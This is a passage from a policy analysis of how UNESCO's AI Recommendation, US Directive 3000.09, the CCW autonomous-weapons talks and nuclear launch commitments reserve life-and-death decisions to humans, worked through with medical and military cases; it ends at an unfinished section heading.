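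Other changes weakened the text. The 2020 wording was that humans might sometimes "have to" rely on AI, so a critic could argue that humans may hand over control only when they have no practical alternative. Changing this to "choose to" removed that argument, though it also made clear that relying on AI is a human decision. The negotiators also accepted Russia's proposal that states apply the Recommendation "on a voluntary basis", although several governments thought this was already obvious.

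The 2020 draft also listed "weaponization" among the ethical issues that AI raises. The final list mentions "dual use" and "security and policing" instead, and the Recommendation now applies only within UNESCO's mandate. The Recommendation is therefore a weak basis for arguments about weapons, which states discuss elsewhere.

Paragraph 68 of the draft said that AI systems should not have legal personality, which prevents a hospital or company from shifting legal responsibility for a death to the software. Japan commented that states should not rule out the idea, but a strong consensus kept the provision.

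### Four cases

The Recommendation applies only to AI systems, which it describes loosely as systems that process data "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". It expressly includes machines that use sensors to perceive their surroundings and act on them, and it lists health care among the areas where AI raises ethical issues.

An implanted defibrillator monitors a patient's heartbeat and shocks her heart if it detects a dangerous rhythm. She may lose consciousness within seconds, so no doctor could approve the shock in time. If the device only compares her heart rate with limits that a cardiologist has set, it may not be an AI system. If it has learned from data to recognise dangerous rhythms, it probably is one, and it makes a life and death decision every time it gives or withholds a shock.

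Letting the implanted device act on its own must be one of the exceptions that "as a rule" allows in paragraph 36, because waiting for a human would kill the patient. Paragraph 26 is harder to satisfy. Either the exception carries over from paragraph 36, or the cardiologist made the final determination months earlier, when she implanted and programmed the device. The text doesn't clearly support either reading, but without one of them paragraph 26 would rule out a device that saves lives.

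Emergency braking software detects an obstacle and brakes if the driver doesn't. Many of the collisions it prevents would have killed nobody, so the clause may not apply to a decision that involves only a risk of death. This makes little practical difference, because the case for an exception is as strong as it is for the defibrillator.

If the car can't stop, its software may have to choose between hitting a cyclist and swerving towards a pedestrian, which is a life and death decision. The driver has no time to make it, and the engineers can only make it years ahead, for people they know nothing about. The Recommendation doesn't specify whether a decision made that early counts as final human determination.

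Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it, and software ranks them by their chance of survival. Here a doctor normally has time to decide. The software may rank the patients, but under both paragraphs the doctor should choose between them.

The hospital might reply that its ethics committee wrote the ranking rule, so humans have already decided and the software only applies their decision. It could argue that if a cardiologist's settings are enough for a defibrillator, a committee's rule should be enough for allocating a bed. The best answer is that a decision made in advance should count only when nobody could make one in time. That limit fits the purpose of the clause, but it isn't in the text. In an epidemic, the hospital could also argue that its doctors are too busy to compare hundreds of patients, and the words "as a rule" in the clause allow that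 argument.

The clause applies most clearly to withdrawing treatment. Suppose a patient depends on a ventilator and software estimates her chance of recovery at 2%. Switching off the ventilator will almost certainly kill her, nobody can undo it, and the decision can usually wait until the next day. A human must therefore decide, and it is hard to think of a good reason for an exception.

Even here, the text leaves open *which* human decides, so national medical law has to settle the roles of the doctor, the family and the courts. It also leaves open how far the doctor may rely on the 2%.

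Deciding to continue treatment is different from deciding to stop it, because doctors can reconsider the next day. A hospital could probably let software keep a patient's ventilator running until a person decides otherwise. A drafter who wants this result should use irreversibility as the criterion, since "life and death" could describe either decision.

### What force the clause has

A patient can't sue a hospital for breaching paragraph 26. According to UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation on the Ethics* (2020), a working paper for the experts, states do not ratify a recommendation and are free to decide how to apply it. UNESCO invites them to report on the measures they have taken, generally every four years. Its constitution makes reporting on its recommendations an obligation of membership, so a government can owe a report even if it has done nothing to apply the clause.

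Paragraph 49 adds a readiness assessment to help a country find out how prepared it is to apply the Recommendation, for example in its laws, education and infrastructure. It is available to "interested" states, a word the negotiators added. Russia still objected that the monitoring provisions put too much emphasis on evaluation, which it did not regard as UNESCO's job. The assessment covers a whole country, and the paragraph doesn't provide for anyone to inspect how a hospital allocates its beds. A completed assessment is therefore poor evidence that a country follows the clause on life and death.

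The clause protects a patient only if her country has its own rule. Italy has one in Article 7 of its AI law, which always leaves medical decisions to professionals and so gives the recommended result in both hospital cases. But a legislature can adopt the same rule for its own reasons, so crediting UNESCO with a national law would be better supported by a reference to the Recommendation in the law or its preparatory papers. GPD expected many governments to turn to texts like the Recommendation for guidance because there was no global treaty on AI.

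The United States was not a member of UNESCO in 2021, so it attended the negotiations on the Recommendation as an observer and did not take part in adopting it. It rejoined in 2023, which made it one of the states the text addresses, but announced in July 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026. After that it will have no duty to report. Leaving will not change the legal position of an American hospital or carmaker, because the clause never bound them. An American hospital can still adopt the clause as its own policy, since the Recommendation also offers ethical guidance to everyone who develops or uses AI, including private companies.

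## Applying the US policy on human judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is far more detailed than UNESCO's clause, and it binds the department's own staff. The department issued the directive in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in January 2023. It requires staff to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

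### Which text is in force

In June 2026 President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and called for annual reviews of it.

No update to the policy appears to have been published by 2 December. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published that day, covers plans for a new command for drones and other unmanned weapons but doesn't mention an update. The department may have issued one privately, since it approved a new targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The January 2023 version is therefore the one to work from, after a check that nothing newer has replaced it.

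NSPM-11 leaves open whether the department will keep the human judgment standard. It calls for an update that fits a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while keeping AI controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed, which a person on the loop could provide. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He was also concerned that it might limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego 2026).

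### Does the directive apply?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not the force they use is lethal. It applies only within the department, so the CIA is outside it. It also excludes:

- cyber capabilities;
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone;
- mines and unexploded ordnance;
- unguided munitions, and those that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire;
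- autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

The last exclusion may be the most important in practice. Suppose software ranks 500 buildings for attack, an officer approves the list in an afternoon, and aircraft drop guided bombs on the buildings. The department can treat the software as outside the directive because it doesn't fire anything, and the bombs only hit targets that a person has selected. The directive then doesn't require anyone to show that the officer could properly consider 500 buildings in that time.

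*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would require the department to extend the directive to mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change".

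### Which category is the weapon in?

The category depends mainly on who selects the target.

| Category | Who selects the target | What a person can or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator | Select an individual target or a specific group of targets |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Be able to stop the attack before it does unacceptable damage |
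| Other autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | Nothing further after activation |

A *specific target group* is a discrete set of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who chooses such a group has selected the targets. A model of tank is too general to count, so an operator who chooses "any tank of that model" has left the selection to the weapon.

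The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find and identify potential targets, show them to the operator, determine when to fire and steer the missile. A "fire and forget" missile is semi-autonomous even if nobody can call it back. In Baum and Laux's terms, an operator who selects the target is in the loop, whatever happens afterwards, while the operator of a supervised autonomous weapon is on the loop.

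### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (making it available for operational use). The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

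In the first review, the officials check that the design allows for appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also be able to complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input from an operator. In the second review, the officials check the results of testing and training, and whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct bad behaviour. Lawyers must have completed a preliminary review by the first of these reviews and a full one by the second.

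An approved weapon needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment change substantially, or if the enemy's expected countermeasures do. The directive doesn't specify how much retraining of an AI model would count as substantial.

These approvals are the policy's clearest examples of decisions reserved to humans. Named officials must decide whether the department develops and fields an autonomous weapon, even though nobody has to approve the attacks it later makes.

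Four groups of weapons are exempt from senior review:

1. semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
2. operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks;
3. operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed vehicles or vessels which are remotely piloted or autonomous;
4. autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer aimed at a drone's radio.

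The last three exemptions apply only to *materiel* targets, meaning equipment rather than people. An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and ordinary approval, and its design must allow appropriate human judgment. The department should also document why the weapon is exempt.

Any of the four officials involved can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive doesn't define that phrase or limit how long a waiver lasts. The human judgment standard still applies after a waiver, but the three officials no longer have to verify that the weapon meets it. Requests may become more common as the armed forces hurry to acquire such weapons. The Army, for example, plans to speed up the fielding of "autonomous fires" by fiscal 2028, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project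 Agincourt*.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The directive doesn't define this phrase, but the United States explained it in a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons. It argued that no fixed level of judgment suits every case, because the right level varies with the weapon, the kind of warfare, the circumstances and even the function within a single weapon. For example, an officer considering a strike on a parked lorry may have an hour to study it, while the crew of a ship under missile attack may have a few seconds. A minimum level that the crew could meet would be far too low for the officer.

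The definitions also show that the directive doesn't require a person to approve each engagement. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and it sets out how to get such a weapon approved. That process would have no weapons to review if a person had to approve every engagement.

Human judgment can therefore be exercised earlier. The reviewers look for it in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon, which include a commander's decision about whether to use it, where, for how long and against what. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war and their rules of engagement.

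The Pentagon justifies this flexibility largely by the speed of warfare. Its 2026 targeting doctrine argues that faster warfare and adversaries' progress in AI may require fully autonomous systems. A weapon that needs approval for each shot also can't fire once the enemy jams its radio link. NSPM-11 adds that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians. The directive accepts some risk of error in return, stating that minimising failures doesn't mean eliminating risk by "never engaging targets".

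Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepted that the department was serious about having policies and procedures. But it called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security problems that these weapons raise, and found that the directive did not radically change the 2012 policy.

The argument against requiring a single level of judgment is sound, but it doesn't justify having no minimum. Suppose a commander sends out an autonomous weapon, relying on a week-old report that no civilians are nearby. She has exercised some judgment, but an investigator would find no clear measure in the directive of whether it was enough. The department could set minimums for particular kinds of weapon without slowing down a ship's defences. For example, it could limit the time between a commander's last check of the area and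 the attack.

### A ship's automatic defence against missiles

A destroyer has a radar-controlled gun that, once switched on, finds incoming missiles, chooses which to shoot first and fires. An officer watches a screen and can stop the gun.

The directive applies because the gun selects its own targets. The gun is autonomous, and it is operator-supervised because the officer can stop it in time. It needs no senior review because it defends a crewed ship against a sudden attack and fires only at equipment.

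The captain exercises most of the human judgment before the missiles appear, by deciding when to switch the gun on and which directions it may fire in. If a friendly aircraft is due to approach from the east, she can prevent the gun from firing in that direction. The officer at the screen may have time to stop a mistaken engagement, but he probably can't assess each missile.

Small changes could cost the gun its exemption:

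- **No supervisor.** If nobody can stop the gun in time, it is no longer operator-supervised and needs senior review.
- **Attack.** If the ship uses the same gun to hunt drones over an enemy coast, it is no longer defending itself, so the commander needs specific approval first.
- **Boats with crews.** An attack boat is equipment, but it has people on board. The text of the exemption doesn't settle whether the boat is then still a materiel target, so a careful programme manager would ask for a review.

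If the navy moves the gun to an uncrewed vessel, it remains exempt under the third exemption, provided that someone still supervises it.

### A loitering munition that chooses among vehicles

A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives onto it and explodes. Its category depends on what the operator tells it to attack.

| Operator's instruction | Category | Senior review |
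|---|---|---|
| Attack this lorry, which she has picked out on video | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Attack any one of the six tanks in this column | Semi-autonomous, because the column is a specific target group | No |
| Attack any tank of this model within ten kilometres | Autonomous | Before development and before fielding |

A weapon can therefore choose among vehicles and still be semi-autonomous, as in the second case. In the third case, the munition is operator-supervised if the operator can call off the attack, but it still needs senior review because it isn't being used for defense.

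A munition that can carry out all three instructions needs the review, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons does not cover those with an autonomous mode. A software update that let an existing munition carry out the third instruction would also require the review. Until the officials approve the update, a commander may not give the munition that instruction.

The second case becomes harder if the munition has to wait. While it circles, two of the six tanks may leave the column and two identical ones, which the operator never selected, may join it. For homing weapons that find their target after launch, the directive relies on procedures to maximise the *probability* that only the selected targets are in view when the sensor switches on. These procedures work better for a missile that arrives in two minutes than for a munition that circles for two hours. The directive sets no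 time limit itself and leaves it to the commander's intentions.

In the third case, the senior officials would ask what else in the area might look like a target, such as a captured tank with friendly troops inside, and how the munition stops when its time runs out. The commander then judges the whole area, including who lives there and how quickly that could change. The directive doesn't specify where appropriate use ends, but a commander could easily defend using the munition for twenty minutes over an empty desert and would find it harder to defend six hours over the edge of a town.

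### The new targeting doctrine and the promise of a human in the loop

The targeting doctrine of April 2026 sets out how the US armed forces decide what to fire at. It is unclassified but unpublished, and the public knows about it from Bloomberg's report, which NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

A new chapter describes current practice as having a human in the loop who initiates actions. It envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the person on the loop. It warns that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide any.

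According to Bloomberg, the chapter forecasts what the armed forces may need and doesn't authorise any particular weapon. If AI starts an attack while a person only monitors it, the weapon would still count as autonomous under the directive and need senior review, unless an exemption applied.

The Pentagon, now also called the Department of War, told Bloomberg that it "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the department went further, saying that the position in Directive 3000.09 is that a human operator has always been in the loop.

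The 2023 directive contains no such requirement, and it doesn't even require senior review for some weapons that fire without further human input. The statement to Bloomberg could still accurately describe current practice, depending on what "critical" and "AI" mean. The destroyer's gun, for instance, might follow fixed rules that the department doesn't count as AI. The department is also not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. But the department can change its practice without amending any text, so the statement is weak evidence that a decision is reserved for humans.

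### Contractors that restrict government use

A supplier can try to reserve decisions to humans through its own terms of use. The Pentagon asked Anthropic for unrestricted access to its Claude models, but the company was unwilling to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that current frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them.

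NSPM-11 now requires government agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that the armed forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits. They can make exceptions for up to a year at a time, and must report each one to the White House.

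The rule plainly covers a company that can switch off its model remotely. It is less clear whether the rule covers a company that writes "no autonomous weapons" into its terms but could enforce them only in court. An agency could argue that a court order would also prevent use. Either way, a supplier's terms are now an unreliable guarantee that a person will make a military decision.

### The Senate's defence bill

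The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defence policy bill, would put the human judgment standard into law. The committee finished marking up the draft on 10 June 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the department would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment".

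The directive's central rule is weaker because it concerns design, so a weapon can comply even if its operator never uses the controls. But the directive also repeats an ethical principle that staff *will* exercise appropriate judgment when they use AI. The bill would make something close to that principle a legal duty for all the weapons it covers.

It would also require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something fails. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its selection of targets, which would help an investigator work out what the operator could have known. A munition that flies beyond radio range might not meet the supervision requirement, although the committee largely endorsed autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. A separate provision deals with nuclear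 launch.

The bill would write the directive's review process into statute, so the department could no longer abolish it alone. A survey by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, gives some reason to want that. The office surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The sample is small, some of the projects were at an early stage, and the principles are separate from Directive 3000.09. But the directive refers to the department's strategy for responsible AI and requires monitoring before fielding, so the answers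 raise doubts about how well internal policy works.

The provisions are not yet law. In mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass a joint version of the House and Senate bills, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the legislation's future uncertain, mainly because of disputes over spending and Iran. Negotiators were still working on the text later that month, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

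The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Its provisions on human judgment could well return, because they largely follow a bill that Senator Jack Reed introduced with a colleague in June. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) lists Reed as next in line to chair the Senate committee, now that the Democrats have won the Senate.

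## What states have agreed on human control of autonomous weapons

The US directive binds only the US Defense Department. Since 2014, states have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. They now agree that these weapons need human control, but their agreed text isn't legally binding and doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

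### The convention and its rule of consensus

The CCW restricts weapons through separate protocols, for example on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal that all the others support. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the main states that have used this rule to prevent treaty negotiations.

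A Group of Governmental Experts does the detailed work. It met for ten days a year from 2024 to 2026, chaired by Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands. Its task was to formulate "elements of an instrument" without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could work on the same draft.

The group's starting point was a set of guiding principles from 2019. Under one of them, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because accountability cannot be transferred to machines. This principle makes humans accountable for an attack but does not specify who decides on one.

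### Which weapons the elements cover

The group adopted its elements by consensus at the end of its last session. The official date is 4 September 2026, although the meeting ran into the early hours of the 5th. The final report is document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (2026). A drafter should quote that document rather than an earlier draft, because the wording changed until the last evening.

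The elements concern weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. According to a United Nations transcript from the final day, the chair stated for the record that the group understood this description to depend on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. Attack planners who choose a particular formation of vehicles have chosen a specific group of targets. If they choose only a class of targets and the system picks the objects within it, the description covers the system. The US directive makes much the same distinction between a column of tanks and a model of tank.

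### What people must do

The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December from the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), contains the most detailed provisions on the human role. Under this draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law, including international humanitarian law. International humanitarian law requires parties to an armed conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions in attack.

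The draft spreads the human role over four stages:

| Stage | What states should ensure |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Lawyers review the weapon, engineers test it in realistic conditions, and commanders and operators receive training |
| Planning an attack | A human assesses the legal obligations; those responsible limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements |
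| During the attack | The system can't significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention; someone can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself |
| Afterwards | The state investigates incidents that may have broken the law |

The draft sets no figures, so the state using the weapon decides whether two hours or twenty is short enough. It also doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon in flight, because a self-destruct mechanism can replace a person who could stop it.

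The draft most clearly reserves to humans the decision to change the mission parameters. If a commander tells a drone to attack tanks and it finds none, it may not switch to lorries until a person intervenes.

Most of these measures are worded as things states "should" do, but the draft's prohibitions are stricter. The draft forbids states to use a weapon if they cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires.

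### What changed before adoption

On 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph against states manufacturing, acquiring or transferring weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's meeting, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have.

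Switzerland called the resulting draft the minimum basis for going further, and Brazil said that further dilution would be untenable. More cuts followed within two days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists them:

- references to the design and development of weapons;
- references to international law other than humanitarian law;
- the reference to ethical considerations;
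- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

Human Rights Watch blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text. Switzerland and Brazil could have blocked the weaker version, but then there would have been no text. Requiring consensus therefore favours states that would be content with no agreement.

The report kept the requirement of human control. The chair presented it a week later and said that it requires control and human judgment and specifies how people exercise them, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch does not list the limits on targets, time and area among the cuts, so they probably remain in some form. But a rights group said that the measures to reduce harm to civilians appeared weaker, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous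 weapons talks in Geneva*.

In the automatic transcripts, both the chair and Türkiye's delegate refer to "control and human judgment", without "context-appropriate". If the final report uses the same word order, "human" would describe only the judgment, and a government could argue that software may supply part of the control.

Before joining the consensus, Türkiye also stated for the record that it read the text as creating no new legal obligations and not requiring constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The second point is hard to dispute, since the elements describe how states may use weapons that choose their own targets.

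### Three formulas and one drone

The elements would cover a drone that a commander releases to attack any armoured vehicle in a given area for two hours, with nobody approving the individual attacks. They apply because "any armoured vehicle" is a class of targets and the drone selects which vehicles in that class to attack.

| Formula | Who uses it | What it would forbid |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Forty-two states in a joint statement of September 2025; campaigners for a treaty | On a strict reading, the whole mission; on a looser one, a mission whose effects the commander can't foresee and limit |
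| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | The expert group's December 2025 draft | The mission in places where its limits don't keep the risk to civilians within the law |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | The US Defense Department | The mission if the commander exercised too little judgment for the circumstances, with no fixed minimum |

The strict reading of "meaningful human control" follows from the common objection that, with these weapons, a machine determines where, when and against what it uses force. The drone determines all three within the two hours. A defender of the looser reading would answer that the commander controls the drone through the limits she sets. The phrase doesn't show which reading is right, so a treaty that used it would need to define it.

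The commander has limited the type of target, the area and the duration, but not the number of attacks, so under the December draft she should add a maximum, such as three. She must also consider what else in the area has armour. An armoured ambulance fits her instruction, even though existing law protects it. The mission would be easy to justify over an empty desert, but on a road that ambulances use it would probably be unlawful unless the drone could reliably recognise them.

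That draft also does not specify how late the commander's last decision may come. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair had asked delegations whether people could exercise context-appropriate control before the system selects a target. The draft's emphasis on limits set in advance suggests that people can exercise such control, at least in some situations.

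The US formula probably permits the desert mission too, if senior officials have approved the weapon. The Cove, a professional development site of the Australian Army, calls the US wording and similar British and NATO formulas "siblings" because they all rest on the same law of war. One British policy document combines the rival phrases and describes meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". A commander can therefore learn little from the adjectives. A drafter who wants to prohibit the two-hour mission should set a maximum time or require approval of each target.

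### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. Human Rights Watch (2021) reported that the ICRC's president took the same position.

In a working paper for the group's last session, the ICRC (2026) recommended two additions to the elements. States would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly", and would restrict all others to targeting *military objectives by nature*, which are inherently military things such as tanks. This category excludes a civilian lorry that becomes a military objective only because someone uses it to carry ammunition.

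This proposal would probably allow the drone to hunt tanks if its other limits were strict enough. The crew might die, but the drone's target would be the vehicle. The drone would not be allowed to hunt lorries, because it would have to determine how each one was being used, and it would never be allowed to hunt soldiers on foot.

The ban on targeting people would in effect require a human to make any decision to attack a person. Armed forces could still attack soldiers, who are usually lawful targets, but a human would have to select them. The ban is easier to check than "meaningful" control, because an inspector can examine what a weapon's software is set to recognise. It wouldn't require a human to decide on each attack on a tank, even when the attack is certain to kill the crew. The December draft came close to the same rule, but it only included restricting the weapons to "military objects"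 among the things states should do.

### Why the United States and Russia resist a treaty

Both governments prefer national guidelines to binding international rules and argue that existing law is enough. Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It accepted that human control is important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It also expected the weapons to reduce the harm war does.

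The United States has long argued that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon, and in September it sought flexibility in the passages on judgment, Reuters reported. It also distrusts international regulation of military AI more generally. It voted against a 2025 resolution on military AI, warning of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

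Existing law covers the worst results, such as an attack on a bus full of civilians, which is illegal whether a pilot or a drone's operator launches the weapon. But the law doesn't specify how recently someone must have checked the area, or how long a weapon may search it alone. One army could require a check every ten minutes and another only a check before launch, and both could claim to exercise human control. Russia's point about reducing harm is a reason not to ban every autonomous weapon, but it isn't a reason to oppose limits on time and area.

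### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties hold a review conference every five years. At the 2021 conference, they told the expert group to consider proposals and "elaborate" possible measures. By September 2026, 70 of the 128 parties were ready to negotiate binding rules. Human Rights Watch took this figure from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

The Seventh Review Conference began in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week, according to The News International's *UN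 talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Delegations reached the compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 elaborating an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. Anews reports that the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form in 2028, which could be a binding protocol. The conference's president said some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak.

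The new mandate is to elaborate an instrument, which is a real advance on the 2021 mandate to elaborate "possible measures". But the same states can block a binding protocol in 2028. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the new mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

### The votes in the General Assembly

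The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block its resolutions on autonomous weapons. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on them in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes on them in December.

In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution calling for negotiation of an instrument. The ICRC said 163 states were in favour, in a statement quoted by Anews, but it did not name the states against. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) reports that the committee's vote a year earlier was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. The 2025 resolution asked only that the CCW complete the elements with a view to future negotiations, so support grew even though the 2026 request was stronger.

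The full UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. In 2024 the vote was 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, and Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against.

These resolutions aren't binding, but the Assembly could start treaty negotiations that no single state could veto. Stop Killer Robots suggested this before the Review Conference. States have concluded treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions outside the CCW, but Russia says that discussing autonomous weapons outside the CCW would be counterproductive. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it, so if the United States and Russia stayed out, their own policies would still determine how much human judgment their use of autonomous weapons requires.

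## Reading the nuclear launch commitments and the US–China statements

Most commitments to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons are a single sentence long, and only one of the main ones, in a US statute, is law. They also differ in how much of the process leading to a launch they cover. The policy the United States announced in 2022 covers nearly all of it, while the sentence Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on in 2024 covers only the decision to use the weapons.

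### Six steps to a launch

Suppose American satellites detect what look like five missiles rising from another country. Six steps lead from that signal to an American nuclear strike:

1. **Sensing.** Satellites and radars pick up heat and movement, and software turns the signals into five tracks.
2. **Warning assessment.** Officers judge whether the tracks are missiles, a rocket carrying a satellite or a fault in a sensor.
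3. **Advice on options.** Staff tell the president what is happening and which responses are available.
4. **The order.** The president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
5. **Transmission.** Staff confirm that the order is genuine and send it to the forces.
6. **Release.** Crews launch the weapons.

AI could do some of the work at each of the six steps. Software might rate the attack as 97% certain and put a large counterstrike at the top of a list of responses. The president would still give the order herself, but she would have only minutes and might be relying on a warning and a list that no person had checked. A reader therefore needs to know which steps a commitment covers.

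### The American and allied commitments

In its *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" covers assessing warnings and advising the president, and "executing" covers transmitting the order and releasing the weapons. This commitment is stricter than the Pentagon's rule for conventional weapons, which doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

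The word "critical" is open to interpretation because the review doesn't define it. If software that filters satellite data before an officer sees it removes the signal of a real missile or lets a reflection through, everyone later in the process works from that mistake, even though the filtering might seem routine. The review is also only policy, so a later administration can replace it.

In the same year, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement" for the same critical actions as the US review. A resolution discussed below, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), quotes this wording as long-standing British and French policy. The wording may require less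 than the US review does for each action, because an officer who is only on the loop might count as having control and involvement.

Section 1638 of the US defence act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, deals mainly with what happens after the president decides. It states that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, and mentions how weapons function, the validation of messages from commanders, and the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires "positive human actions". This principle requires someone to act, so a missile that launches unless an officer stops it would violate it.

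Section 1638 doesn't mention warnings or advice. It is a statement of policy with no penalty attached, though a president can't repeal it alone.

### The Biden–Xi sentence of November 2024

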